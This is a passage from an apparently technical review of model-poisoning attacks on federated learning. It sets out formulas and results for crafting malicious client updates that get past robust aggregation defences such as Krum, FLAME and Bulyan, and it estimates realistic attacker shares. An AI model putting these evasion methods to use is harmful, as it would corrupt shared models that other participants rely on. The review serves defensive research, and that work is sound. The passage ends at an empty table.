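Non-IID data also give an attacker more room to send false updates. Fang and colleagues found that their attacks on the trimmed mean and the median produced higher error rates as the clients' data became less alike, though the error without an attack rose too.

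### Full against partial knowledge

Fang and colleagues ran their attacks with both full and partial knowledge. The partial-knowledge attacker controls 20 of the 100 clients, trains them honestly, and averages the results. If the average for a parameter is above the current global value, the attacker assumes that honest training is raising that parameter.

Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker wants to send values just below the lowest benign one. It doesn't know that value, so it sends values three to four estimated standard deviations below the mean, or above the mean if it expects the parameter to fall. If the benign values follow a normal distribution and the estimates are right, such a value has a 90% to 99.8% chance of lying beyond all 80 benign ones. In the ten-client example, the malicious clients would send values between 0.45 and 0.60, and the trimmed mean would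 be 0.95, the same as with full knowledge.

To attack Krum, the attacker runs Krum on its own honestly trained models and a false one, and looks for the largest harmful step at which Krum still selects the false model. If no step works, the attacker adds copies of the false model until some step does.

Each cell of the table gives the error rate in percent without an attack, with partial knowledge and with full knowledge.

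| Data and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 14 / 72 / 80 | 12 / 23 / 52 | 13 / 19 / 29 |
| MNIST, neural network | 11 / 75 / 77 | 6 / 14 / 23 | 6 / 28 / 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 16 / 90 / 91 | 10 / 26 / 28 | 9 / 21 / 29 |
| Colorectal tissue images, neural network | 29 / 73 / 81 | 17 / 69 / 69 | 17 / 57 / 63 |
| Breast-cancer records, neural network | 3 / 17 / 17 | 2 / 14 / 15 | 3 / 17 / 18 |

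In 11 of the 15 cases, attacks with partial knowledge did more than four fifths of the damage done with full knowledge. The gap was small in every case for Krum, probably because Krum selects a single update and uses it unchanged. The gap was largest for logistic regression with the trimmed mean, where error rose by 11 points with partial knowledge and by 40 with full knowledge.

For the neural network on MNIST with the trimmed mean, the attacker guessed the direction correctly for 76% of the parameters. The mean of the malicious clients' honest updates would agree with the overall mean for about 65% of parameters even if the clients had nothing in common, because those updates are a fifth of the ones that determine the direction. Subtracting the 24% guessed wrong leaves a net push on about half of the parameters. In that experiment, partial knowledge also did about half the damage of full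 knowledge (8 points against 17), though this may be a coincidence, since damage isn't proportional to the size of the push. With 50 clients instead of 100, and the same malicious share, the attacker guessed correctly for 72%.

The gap also depends on which global model the operator keeps. The table describes the last one. When Fang and colleagues instead kept the model with the lowest test error from the whole run, the median's error on MNIST under the partial-knowledge attack was 11% instead of 28%. With full knowledge it was still 32%. So the less informed attacker had left at least one good model along the way, and an operator who saved it would have avoided most of the harm. (This flatters the operator slightly, because the choice used the test data.)

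On average, the 20 malicious clients together held about 12,000 MNIST images, 800 tissue images or 91 breast-cancer records. In a separate experiment with only 6,000 MNIST images in the whole federation, they held about 1,200. The partial-knowledge attack still raised the error of logistic regression from 12% to 27% with the trimmed mean and from 13% to 19% with the median. These increases were at least as large as with ten times the data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's data, because the honest clients also had less data and the images were spread evenly. But the result fits the formula for the error of the mean. Each client normally takes one training step per round on a small batch, so the number of independent updates depends on the number of clients and very little on how many examples each one stores.

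In the same experiment, Fang and colleagues also tested data poisoning. They let an attacker who knew every client's data use ten days of GPU time to compute 240 poisoned training examples. Placing these on the malicious clients raised the error under the trimmed mean by at most one point, far less than using the data to estimate updates did.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also consider an attacker who has only the compromised clients' updates. The table compares their full-knowledge results on CIFAR-10 with those of *XFED*, which ran Min-Max and Min-Sum with only the compromised clients' updates. Results are given as accuracy lost, in percentage points. Both papers used 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and IID data.

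| Rule | Min-Max, full knowledge | Min-Max, partial knowledge | Min-Sum, full knowledge | Min-Sum, partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 27.8 | 20.6 | 30.8 | 18.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 41.6 | 16.0 | 33.5 | 17.2 |
| Median | 34.7 | 20.5 | 39.6 | 19.5 |

An attacker with partial knowledge does about 40% to 75% of the damage. Some of the difference must come from the training, because the unattacked models reached 80% to 82% accuracy in *XFED* and 66% to 68% in the earlier paper. This comparison is weaker evidence than the results of Fang and colleagues, who changed only the attacker's knowledge.

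### Where the data come from

An attacker with a large dataset can divide it into parts and train on each part as if it belonged to a separate client. This gives the attacker one independent update per part without taking over anyone's device. These updates are a good estimate of the real clients' updates if the attacker's data resemble the clients' data.

Public data of a similar kind may be just as plentiful, but they are biased. Photographs in a public collection differ from the ones people take on their phones, and downloading more of them doesn't remove the difference. The experiments provide little evidence of how much this matters. Fang and colleagues divide each benchmark among all clients, including malicious ones, and *XFED* nearly always does the same, so the attacker's data come from the same source as everyone else's.

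Compromised clients have data from the federation, and pooling data from several clients reduces the bias in each client's data. However, the clients have to exchange their honest updates, or the means and spreads of those updates, in every round before the server's deadline. *XFED* argues that sustaining this contact among very many devices takes many resources and is easy to detect.

A single client has the right kind of data, but that data is biased. The client also can't use it to measure how much clients differ from one another. Splitting the data into parts doesn't help, because the parts differ only by chance, while two clients may differ in handwriting, habits or patients. A hospital with thousands of records has the same problem, even though its update has very little random error.

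An attacker with only fake clients has to find data elsewhere. Records of a rare disease are much harder to find than pictures of pets, but medical data aren't always scarce. Fang and colleagues, for example, got their tissue images from Kaggle, a website where anyone can download datasets.

A federation can be open to anyone even when its data are hard to get. Huang and colleagues give the example of researchers who study life with a rare disease. The researchers may not be allowed to see who has the disease, so they invite the public to take part. Participants may want to stay anonymous for fear that an insurer or employer will learn of their condition. An attacker can easily join such a study but has no patients' data and can't find out whose device to take over.

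Even when data are available, collecting them takes work. To attack a model of how people use a piece of software, the attacker would have to use the software or get recordings from someone who does. Huang and colleagues point out that an attack without this step is easier to automate and to repeat against many federations, which is one reason they are interested in synthetic data.

An attacker can also use a small amount of data without estimating anything about the other clients. Wang and colleagues study federations in which every client adds noise to its update for privacy. If their attacker doesn't even know how many clients there are, each malicious client trains to increase the error on its own data, and hopes that the error on everyone else's data rises too. An attacker who knows the number of clients can do more. It trains one model honestly, treats the result as the average of the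 benign ones, and puts it into what is in effect Blanchard and colleagues' formula for controlling a plain average. In the ten-client example, suppose the attacker wants an average of −1 and estimates the benign mean at 1.05. Each of its two clients sends

$$\frac{10 \times (-1) - 8 \times 1.05}{2} = -9.2$$

and the average comes out at −1.04.

### One client acting alone

The attack in *XFED* takes limited data to its extreme, since each malicious client has only its own. The paper calls an attack non-collusive if no malicious client shares information, explicitly or implicitly, with another one or with an outside controller while computing its update. Formally, if $\mathcal{K}_i$ is everything client $i$ knows when it computes the update and $\mathcal{P}_i$ is what it knew beforehand, then for any two malicious clients

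$$(\mathcal{K}_i - \mathcal{P}_i) \cap (\mathcal{K}_j - \mathcal{P}_j) = \emptyset$$

Prior knowledge includes the attack's code, the client's own data and the global models it has seen. This definition is broad enough to cover MPAF, if every fake client carried the same base model in its code, and the crude attack in which each client reverses the sign of its own update. *XFED* mainly contributes a new way to set the size of the update, though it presents itself as the first study of non-collusive model poisoning.

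Each malicious client first trains honestly and obtains $\phi^b$. It then sends

$$\phi^m = \phi^b + \mu\,\psi, \qquad \psi = -\frac{\phi^b}{\lVert \phi^b \rVert}$$

where $\psi$ is a direction of length 1 and $\mu$ is the size of the deviation. (A second version uses only the signs of $\phi^b$ for the direction and usually does less damage.) LIE would use the standard deviation across clients here, but one client can't compute it.

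The client chooses $\mu$ from the global models. For each parameter it lists the recent changes from one global model to the next and takes their median. It also takes the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the changes from that median. If $med$ and $mad$ are the vectors of these values over all parameters, then

$$\mu = \lVert med + \lambda\, mad \rVert$$

Suppose the last five changes in a parameter were 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.90. Their median is 0.11 and their MAD is 0.01, so with $\lambda = 4$ the parameter contributes 0.15. The jump of 0.90 has no effect, which is why *XFED* uses medians. The method assumes that successive global models are about as far apart as the benign models are from one another. The distance between global models is a rough substitute, because averaging removes most of the differences between clients, and *XFED* doesn't claim the two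 distances are equal.

The attack's effect depends heavily on the size of $\lambda$. On MNIST with the FLAME defence, the attack reduced accuracy by 79 points with $\lambda = 4$, but by 34 with $\lambda = 0$ and only 2 with $\lambda = 100$.

The main MNIST test had 100 clients with 600 images each, and every client took part in all 275 rounds. As in most such papers, 20% of the clients were malicious, a share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider unrealistic for large deployments. The Min-Max and Fang attackers had the updates of all 20 compromised clients. From the third column on, the table shows accuracy lost, in percentage points.

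| Rule or defence | Accuracy without attack | XFED | Min-Max | Fang | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95.02% | 81.43 | 17.70 | 85.22 | 83.62 |
| Median | 94.61% | 12.21 | 11.43 | 14.31 | 8.28 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.69% | 15.19 | 13.64 | 21.27 | 14.00 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.57% | 12.50 | 9.08 | 11.91 | 4.69 |
| FLAME | 93.33% | 79.24 | 34.07 | not run | 3.56 |
| FLTrust | 95.49% | 7.35 | 8.25 | not run | 7.20 |

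With FLAME, the attacked model was barely better than guessing. Multi-Krum, a much simpler rule, limited the drop in accuracy to 12.5 points, and FLTrust limited it to 7.35. *XFED* explains that defences like FLAME try to remove outliers and then average the rest, so false updates that don't look like outliers enter the average at full weight. The median and the trimmed mean still limit each parameter separately.

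*XFED* says its attack beats all earlier ones for every combination of aggregation rule and dataset, with rare exceptions for Fang. Its table shows more exceptions, but the attack does about as well as attacks that pool the data of 20 clients. This also holds when data is unevenly spread. In a test on recognising activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone sensors, each of the 30 clients was a real person with 201 to 299 training examples. When the server used FLAME, the attack lowered accuracy by 56 points with each of six malicious clients using one person's data, while Min-Max lowered it by 55 points using the data of all six.

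The attack published in *XFED* uses training data, but it isn't obvious how much the data contribute. The paper's introduction says the attacker has no access to the local data or models of compromised clients, but the threat model gives each malicious client its own training data, and the formula uses them. The introduction probably means that no malicious client sees another's data.

The meaning of $\phi^b$ matters more. *XFED* calls it an update, but defines it as the client's whole trained model, not the change from the global model. If the formula uses the whole model, the attack shrinks every parameter towards zero by the same percentage. A model with parameters (3, 4) has length 5, and with $\mu = 0.8$ the client would send (2.52, 3.36), which is 16% smaller. All the malicious clients would then push in nearly the same direction without communicating, because their models differ from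 the global model by only one training step. For the same reason, shrinking the global model itself would have almost the same effect, so they would hardly need data. If $\phi^b$ is instead the change, the attack reverses an honest update and scales it to a suitable length, and the client's data determine its direction. *XFED* doesn't report results for a version of the attack without honest training, which would show how much the data contribute.

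### Why PoisonedFL does so badly in these tests

PoisonedFL reduced accuracy by only 3.56 percentage points with FLAME on MNIST, although Xie and colleagues report that it breaks FLAME and seven other defences. Both papers also tested it on CIFAR-10, and there is a pattern in how their results differ. The table shows the accuracy lost to PoisonedFL, in percentage points.

| Rule or defence | Xie and colleagues | XFED |
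|---|---|---|
| Median | 55.5 | 38.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.3 | 50.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 55.2 | 3.5 |
| FLAME | 42.6 | 8.9 |
| FLTrust | 54.0 | 6.1 |

The papers' results roughly agree for the trimmed mean and, less closely, for the median. They differ for the three defences that can discard a whole update or give it little weight. Against these defences, PoisonedFL has to shorten its updates until they get through. If it shortens them once every 50 rounds, they take 400 rounds to reach their minimum length. Xie and colleagues trained for 6,000 to 10,000 rounds, while the experiments in *XFED* stopped after 255 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 275 on MNIST. A short run also gives repeated pushes in one direction less time to add up.

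*XFED* gives a different explanation, that PoisonedFL is sensitive to its settings and doesn't carry over from cross-device to cross-silo training. Its results on Purchase support this when the defense is Multi-Krum. After 500 rounds, PoisonedFL had lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in the cross-silo setting, where all 100 clients took part, and by 41.4 points in the cross-device setting, where the server sampled 1% of 10,000 clients each round. With FLAME, the drops were 3.8 and 4.4 points, so the type of federation made almost no difference.

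The two papers may have tested different versions of FLAME. Xie and colleagues used one that groups updates by direction, while *XFED* describes FLAME as discarding updates that lie too far from the current global model. A distance filter would tend to discard PoisonedFL's large early updates and accept XFED's, which are sized to look ordinary.

The honest updates also differed. In Xie and colleagues' tests, each genuine client had about 50 MNIST images, whereas *XFED* gave each client 600 and trained on 256 at a time. Larger batches make honest updates more alike, so a false one stands out more. The share of malicious clients was similar, at about 17% in the tests where PoisonedFL did well and 20% in those where it did badly, so it doesn't explain the gap. IID data don't explain it either, because Xie and colleagues found the attack about as effective on IID data as on non-IID data.

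Training length seems the most likely cause of the Multi-Krum result on CIFAR-10, and the different descriptions of FLAME may explain much of the rest. Running PoisonedFL for several thousand rounds in the *XFED* set-up, against both versions of FLAME, would test this.

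## Attacks trained on invented data

An attacker that has no data for the task can invent some. Huang and colleagues designed an attack that does this, the data-free attack (DFA), and tested it on image classifiers. In every round, the attacker uses the current global model to make artificial images and gives them all the same label. It then trains the global model on them, as an honest client would on real images, and sends the result to the server. Huang and colleagues first presented the attack in 2022 and published the final version in 2023.

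The attacker knows about as little as the one in MPAF or PoisonedFL. It sees no benign updates, holds no data and doesn't know how the server combines or filters updates. All its clients are fake. Huang and colleagues let it control at most half of the clients, because a defence needs honest behaviour to compare against and could hardly find it if most clients were malicious. The attacker does receive the global model, from which it can infer the image size and the number of classes.

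The simplest attack for such an attacker is to send a model with random parameters. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the server rejected nearly all the updates. Multi-Krum accepted 2.6% of them on Fashion-MNIST and 6.6% on CIFAR-10, while Bulyan accepted 3.3% on Fashion-MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. They concluded that changing the model directly was not promising and turned to artificial images. That conclusion seems hasty. A random model lies far from the current one, so a rule that compares distances will reject it, but an attacker can also make smaller changes. PoisonedFL changes the model directly, without any training, and about a third of its updates got past Multi-Krum on Purchase.

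### Two ways of making images

The variant called DFA-R starts from an image of random noise and passes it through a filter, a single layer that computes each pixel of a new image from a small patch of the old one. The global model then gives the new image a probability $p_c$ for each of the $L$ classes, and the attacker adjusts the filter to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{c=1}^{L} \log p_c$$

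This is the cross-entropy between the model's answer and an answer of $1/L$ for every class, and it is lowest when the model finds all classes equally likely. With ten classes, an image to which the model gives 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others scores 4.15. A completely ambiguous image scores 2.30. Only the filter changes during this step, while the noise and the global model stay fixed. The attacker repeats the process until it has enough images, which in the main experiments meant 50 per round. (The number mattered little, and 20 sometimes worked better than 50.)

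DFA-G uses a generator, a small neural network that turns random noise into images. The attacker picks one class $\tilde Y$ at random and keeps it for the whole of training. It then trains the generator's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\max_{\theta}\; -\log p_{\tilde Y}\big(G_\theta(Z)\big)$$

where $Z$ is the noise and $G_\theta(Z)$ the resulting image. If the class is "coat", the generator learns to make images that the global model is sure are not coats. The attacker labels every one of them "coat". Attackers had used generators against federated learning before, but to imitate the other participants' data for a targeted attack.

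It may seem odd that training on meaningless images spoils a model's judgement of real ones. It does so because the model uses the same parameters for both. The last layer of a classifier, for example, usually adds a constant to the score of each class, whatever the image. One training step on an image labelled "coat" raises the constant for "coat" by

$$\eta\,(1 - p_{\text{coat}})$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and lowers the other nine constants by the same amount in total. For an ambiguous DFA-R image, $p_{\text{coat}}$ is 0.1 and the rise is 0.9η. For a DFA-G image, $p_{\text{coat}}$ is almost zero and the rise is almost η. After enough such steps, the model starts to call real shirts coats too.

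DFA-G never changes its class, so its updates push towards the same wrong answer in every round. Xie and colleagues found that attacks lose much of their effect when they push in different directions from round to round. DFA-G's consistency may therefore be part of the reason it works, though nobody seems to have measured its contribution.

Huang and colleagues' explanation for DFA-R, that it makes the global model less confident in its answers, is less convincing. The attacker trains on the ambiguous images with a single label, which teaches the model to be more confident about them. The published description doesn't explain why confidence should fall on real images.

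### The penalty on distance

A model trained only on invented images could end up far from the honest ones, where a distance-based rule would reject it. Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \lVert w - w_t \rVert - \lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert$$

Here $w$ is the malicious model during training, $w_t$ the current global model and $w_{t-1}$ the previous one. The penalty is meant to keep the malicious step about as long as the global model's last step.

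As published, it doesn't do that. The attacker can change only $w$. The second term contains only models that the server has already sent out, so it is constant during training and disappears from the gradient:

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}_d = \frac{w - w_t}{\lVert w - w_t \rVert}$$

This vector has length 1 wherever the malicious model is. Suppose the global model moved by 2 in the last round. A malicious model at a distance of 3 from the current global model gets a penalty of 1, and one at a distance of 1 gets a penalty of −1, but the penalty pulls both towards the global model equally hard. To make the malicious model's distance match the global model's last movement, the penalty would have to push the nearer model outwards. It therefore just favours small updates, and the attacker needs only the current global model to get that effect.

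The preference still increased the damage from both variants under all four aggregation rules that Huang and colleagues tested on Fashion-MNIST. The effect was largest for DFA-R with Multi-Krum, where the share of malicious updates accepted rose from 42% to 70% and the relative loss of accuracy rose from 17.7% to 35.9%. DFA-G gained less. Bulyan accepted 60% of DFA-G's updates without the penalty and 69% with it, although Huang and colleagues say the penalty is what enables DFA-G to pass Bulyan frequently.

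### Results against four rules

Huang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the server drew ten of the clients each round. They used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which is a set of photographed digits. The neural networks were small, with two convolutional layers for Fashion-MNIST and six for the other two datasets. They used only a tenth of the training images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, so each client had about 60 images from the first or 50 from the second. On SVHN each client had about 730. They divided the images with a Dirichlet distribution, a common way to give each client its own random mix of classes. They set its parameter β to 0.5 in the main experiments. Smaller values make the mixes differ more between clients.

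The table gives the relative loss of accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Without an attack or a defence, the models reached 82% on Fashion-MNIST, 50% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on SVHN. LIE and Min-Max used the benign updates. In every test, Huang and colleagues used the version of the Fang attack designed for the trimmed mean and the median, which puts it at a disadvantage against Multi-Krum and Bulyan.

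| Dataset and rule | Fang | LIE | Min-Max | DFA-R | DFA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum | 10.4 | 11.3 | 17.9 | 35.9 | 21.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Bulyan | 16.9 | 8.5 | 30.7 | 13.7 | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean | 62.3 | 27.0 | 53.9 | 73.3 | 37.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, median | 25.5 | 10.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 31.8 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Bulyan | 43.3 | 37.2 | 57.6 | 55.6 | 56.6 |
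| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 72.2 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 51.0 | 26.0 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 52.4 |
| SVHN, Multi-Krum | 4.8 | 6.0 | 67.4 | 29.9 | 69.4 |
| SVHN, Bulyan | 15.1 | 41.7 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 50.4 |
| SVHN, trimmed mean | 77.2 | 45.6 | 50.5 | 51.1 | 52.2 |
| SVHN, median | 30.6 | 2.8 | 49.6 | 20.8 | 24.3 |

On CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, the model lost 51.2% of its accuracy under DFA-G and 44.4% under Min-Max. On SVHN with the median, it lost 24.3% under DFA-G and 49.6% under Min-Max. Huang and colleagues attribute Min-Max's advantage on SVHN to the dataset being more complex, where knowing the benign updates helps.

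They conclude that their attacks do about as well as the others, and slightly better in most settings. One of the two DFA variants has the highest loss in eight of the 12 rows, but in five of those eight it leads by less than two points, which is very little for an average of three runs. This count also uses the better of the two variants in each row, and an attacker that doesn't know the aggregation rule can't tell which one to use. The choice matters a lot. On SVHN with Multi-Krum, DFA-G did more than twice as much damage as DFA-R, while on Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean it did about half as much.

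Averaged over all 12 rows, the loss is 49.9% for Min-Max, 46.2% for DFA-R, 45.3% for DFA-G, 36.8% for Fang and 26.9% for LIE. These averages support the claim of similar damage but not the claim of greater damage. Similar damage is itself striking, because the Min-Max attacker saw every benign update and the DFA attacker saw none.

Some of the SVHN figures are hard to explain. DFA-R removed 77.6% of the accuracy under Bulyan but only 29.9% under Multi-Krum, although Bulyan filters more strictly. This may be due partly to chance and partly to the number of malicious clients, since two in a draw of ten are more than Bulyan is guaranteed to withstand.

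Huang and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 30% on Fashion-MNIST, with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean as defenses. DFA-R usually did the most damage, but Min-Max did more against Multi-Krum when 10% of clients were malicious.

How much the clients' data differ matters more. With Bulyan, all the attacks generally did more damage when the data differed more. DFA-G on SVHN was an exception, with a loss of 71.7% at β = 0.9 and 50.4% at β = 0.5. Huang and colleagues say their attacks could barely deviate without being detected on IID data, because the honest updates were so alike. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, found that PoisonedFL worked about as well on IID data as on non-IID data.

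### How much of the loss the attack caused

The baseline has no defence either, so these losses include any accuracy lost to the robust rule itself. This affects the claim that DFA often halves a model's accuracy, but not the order of the attacks within a row, since all five share the same baseline.

The main results don't include each rule's accuracy without an attack, but the other attacks give a lower bound. If the model reached 73.5% under the mildest attack, the rule can presumably reach at least 73.5% when nobody attacks. If so, DFA lowered accuracy by at least the difference between that figure and the accuracy under DFA. It lowered accuracy by at most the difference between the undefended baseline and the accuracy under DFA, assuming the rule itself doesn't improve the model. The table gives both limits in percentage points, for whichever DFA variant did more damage.

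| Rule | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 21 to 29 | 10 to 26 | 55 to 60 |
| Bulyan | 15 to 22 | 10 to 28 | 54 to 67 |
| Trimmed mean | 38 to 60 | 2 to 38 | 6 to 45 |
| Median | 13 to 21 | 13 to 26 | 19 to 21 |

The evidence is strongest on SVHN with Multi-Krum and Bulyan, where DFA must have lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. It is weakest on CIFAR-10, the dataset Huang and colleagues single out in their abstract. DFA cut accuracy by at least half in 14 of its 24 results, and eight of those 14 are on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, the attack may account for as few as 10 of the 26 points lost.

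The trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 is the most doubtful case. Under every attack, including the usually mild LIE, the model's highest accuracy at any time in the run was between 12.5% and 14.4%, when guessing would give 10%. Yet Huang and colleagues report that DFA is relatively weak in the first rounds, because an untrained global model is a poor guide for making harmful images. If so, the model should have learned something before the attack took hold. The trimmed mean may have trained badly on these data even without an attack, a problem they acknowledge only for the median.

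Robust rules can lose less accuracy than this. Xie and colleagues report the error under every defence without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean, the median and Multi-Krum each added less than one point to the error of plain averaging. On Fashion-MNIST, the median added almost six points and the other two less than one. But their server combined more than a hundred updates per round instead of ten, and the clients' CIFAR-10 data differed less, so these increases can't simply be subtracted from the losses that Huang and colleagues report.

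### What the invented images contribute

Huang and colleagues also ran both variants without training the filter or the generator. An untrained filter turns random noise into different noise, regardless of the global model's output for it. Each table cell gives the relative loss in percent for the untrained and the trained version.

| Variant and dataset | Multi-Krum | Bulyan | Trimmed mean | Median |
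|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA-R, Fashion-MNIST | 18.2 / 35.9 | 23.7 / 13.7 | 37.2 / 73.3 | 21.2 / 24.4 |
| DFA-R, CIFAR-10 | 50.0 / 50.8 | 56.0 / 55.6 | 71.1 / 71.2 | 48.6 / 50.6 |
| DFA-G, Fashion-MNIST | 17.1 / 21.6 | 24.9 / 27.1 | 30.7 / 37.4 | 22.4 / 25.7 |
| DFA-G, CIFAR-10 | 38.6 / 51.2 | 47.8 / 56.6 | 71.4 / 75.0 | 50.6 / 52.4 |

The paper takes these results as confirmation that the training is necessary. For DFA-R on Fashion-MNIST, training doubled the damage under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. But it backfired under Bulyan, which accepted 58% of the updates from the untrained version and only 7% from the trained one.

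On CIFAR-10, training the filter to produce images that confuse the global model, which is the defining step of DFA-R, made almost no difference. With Multi-Krum, the loss was 50.0% without training and 50.8% with it, and the share of updates that got through was 85% and 86%. Labelled noise from the untrained filter did more damage than Min-Max with full knowledge under Multi-Krum (50.0% against 44.4%), though slightly less under the other three rules.

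Almost any training on wrongly labelled images, starting from the current global model, may do this much harm to a small CIFAR-10 model. Or much of the loss may come from the aggregation rule, in which case the choice of images could not matter much. Running the same federation under each rule without an attack would help distinguish these explanations. The evidence for DFA-G is stronger, since training its generator raised the loss by 12.6 points under Multi-Krum and by 8.8 under Bulyan.

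Huang and colleagues also tested the attack with real images in place of invented ones. They gave the attacker images divided in the same way as the honest clients' images, and had it label them all as one class and train with the same distance penalty. The invented images did more damage on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attribute this to having constructed the invented images to be harmful and inconspicuous, and conclude that even an attacker with real data may do better not to use it.

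However, the test covers only one use of real data, and a poor one. Some of the images belong to the chosen class, so their labels are correct and training on them does no harm. The honest clients also hold correctly labelled images of the same kind, and their updates directly counteract those trained on false labels. An attacker with data could instead train honestly to estimate the benign updates, then run Min-Max or the Fang attack on the estimate. Fang and colleagues found that this often did most of the damage possible with full knowledge. Huang and colleagues don't compare DFA with such an attacker, so their result doesn't establish that data are useless. They leave combining real and invented images to future work.

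### Later attacks without data

No independent replication of the DFA results appears to have been published by October 2026. Huang's doctoral dissertation, *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems* (2026), presents the study again with the same main results and measure of success, so it isn't a new test.

It is also unclear how DFA compares with other attacks that need neither data nor benign updates. Huang and colleagues call it the first data-free untargeted attack and say it has no direct baseline. MPAF, from the same year, also needs no data, but neither the 2023 paper nor the dissertation compares DFA with it. Later work on fake clients has mostly built on MPAF. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) uses MPAF to illustrate how little an attacker with fake clients needs to know, and Xie and colleagues compared PoisonedFL with MPAF and six other attacks, but not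 with DFA.

On Fashion-MNIST, PoisonedFL raised the error with Multi-Krum to 78%, compared with 15% for plain averaging without an attack. By Huang and colleagues' measure, this is a relative loss of 74%, about twice DFA-R's 36%. The comparison is rough because PoisonedFL's result comes from thousands of rounds of training, and the attack did far less damage to Multi-Krum in the shorter runs of *XFED*. Only a test of both attacks in the same federation could show which is stronger.

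An attack called "data-free" may still use some data. *DarkFed* (2024) describes what it calls the first data-free backdoor attack, a targeted attack using fake clients that have a substitute dataset but no data for the task. The backdoor worked even when the substitute and task datasets had little in common, as with CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The attack of Li and colleagues is "data-agnostic" in another sense, since it replaces training data with models obtained by eavesdropping on other clients.

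All the DFA experiments used small image classifiers. Huang and colleagues sketch a version for text that replaces the filter with a network that rewrites random sequences of words, and the image generator with a recurrent network. The 2026 dissertation still describes this only as a possible extension. Text is harder to attack this way because a word can't change slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. The attacker therefore can't directly calculate how a small change to the rewriting network alters the global model's answer, and would need some way around this step.

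There also appears to be no published data-free untargeted attack on a large language model trained by federated learning. Research on such models tends to assume that attackers have data. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026), every participant, including the malicious ones, holds its own texts. The participants use LoRA, which keeps the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added matrices. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) warns that poisoned examples can have a large effect in this kind of training, because it makes only a small number of changes to a finished model.

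A lack of data would hardly limit an attacker on general language tasks, since ordinary text is freely available and a language model can write more. Specialised records, such as clinical notes, are harder to imitate. PoisonedFL needs no examples, real or invented, so in principle it could also apply to LoRA's matrices, but Xie and colleagues tested it only on classifiers of images and shopping records.

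## How many clients an attacker can control in real deployments

MPAF, PoisonedFL and DFA need no data and no view of other participants' updates, but in the experiments their attackers control a large share of the clients. Huang and colleagues made 20 of their 100 clients malicious, and most tests in *XFED* also use 20%. In a phone app with a million participants, an attacker would have to control 200,000 phones to reach that share. Assuming that an attacker can do this isn't obviously more realistic than assuming that one can see every update.

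### The case that large systems are safe

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers have greatly overestimated the threat to production systems. The best-known attacks assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious. For Gboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million Android devices.

They classify attackers by whether they craft updates or only corrupt data, whether they see the global model, and whether they act once or in every round. Of the eight combinations, they consider two realistic:

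- An attacker corrupts the data on some devices before training starts and never sees the global model. It doesn't have to break into the training software, so it might reach up to 0.1% of clients.
- An attacker breaks into devices, sees the global model whenever the server selects one of them, and crafts a new update each time. This is much harder, so they put the limit at about 0.01%.

They rule out the other combinations because anyone who can craft updates can also read the global model, and anyone who can read it would do best to craft a new update every time. An attacker who can't read the model has nothing to adapt its data to. Using the app doesn't help an attacker read the global model, because phones make predictions with a separate copy. So even an attacker who needs only the global models has to break into devices or enrol fake ones.

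An attacker would need 100,000 phones to control 0.01% of Gboard's clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a cheap phone costs about $25, so the phones would cost $2.5 million, and enough for a 20% share would cost about $5 billion. The attacker would also have to get past anti-malware software and Android's own checks, and keep up with an app whose training tasks change often. A team with these skills and this many devices could make money from stolen logins, bank fraud or ransomware instead. An insider at the app's developer might control 10% of clients or more, but would probably control the server too and wouldn't need to poison updates.

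The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% are estimates based on surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not on a count of compromised devices. Two of the paper's four authors work at Google, so they know production systems well but also have an interest in the answer.

The price per phone also applies only if the attacker pays for each one separately. *XFED* argues that a single malware campaign can infect many devices, which can then act independently, and cites Android malware such as Triada and Joker as precedents. This would lower the cost per device, but it doesn't explain why someone who controlled so many phones would use them to make a keyboard's predictions worse.

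### How often the server selects a malicious client

Suppose 100 phones out of a million are malicious, which is 0.01%, and the server samples 1,000 phones per round. The chance that a round contains no malicious phone is

$$\left(1 - \frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

so about 90% of rounds have none. When the server does select one, its update is usually the only malicious one among 1,000. Three or more turn up together in about one round in 6,500. If 20% of the phones were malicious, nearly every round would have between 160 and 240 of them.

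A robust aggregation rule can easily handle one malicious update among 1,000, but a single update can ruin a plain average if the server doesn't limit the update's length. Without that limit, an attacker can ruin the average as soon as the server first selects a malicious client, which tends to happen sooner when the server samples more clients. The table assumes that 0.01% of clients are malicious.

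| Clients sampled per round | Rounds with at least one malicious client | Expected number of such rounds in 500 | Share of the round that one client makes up |
|---|---|---|---|
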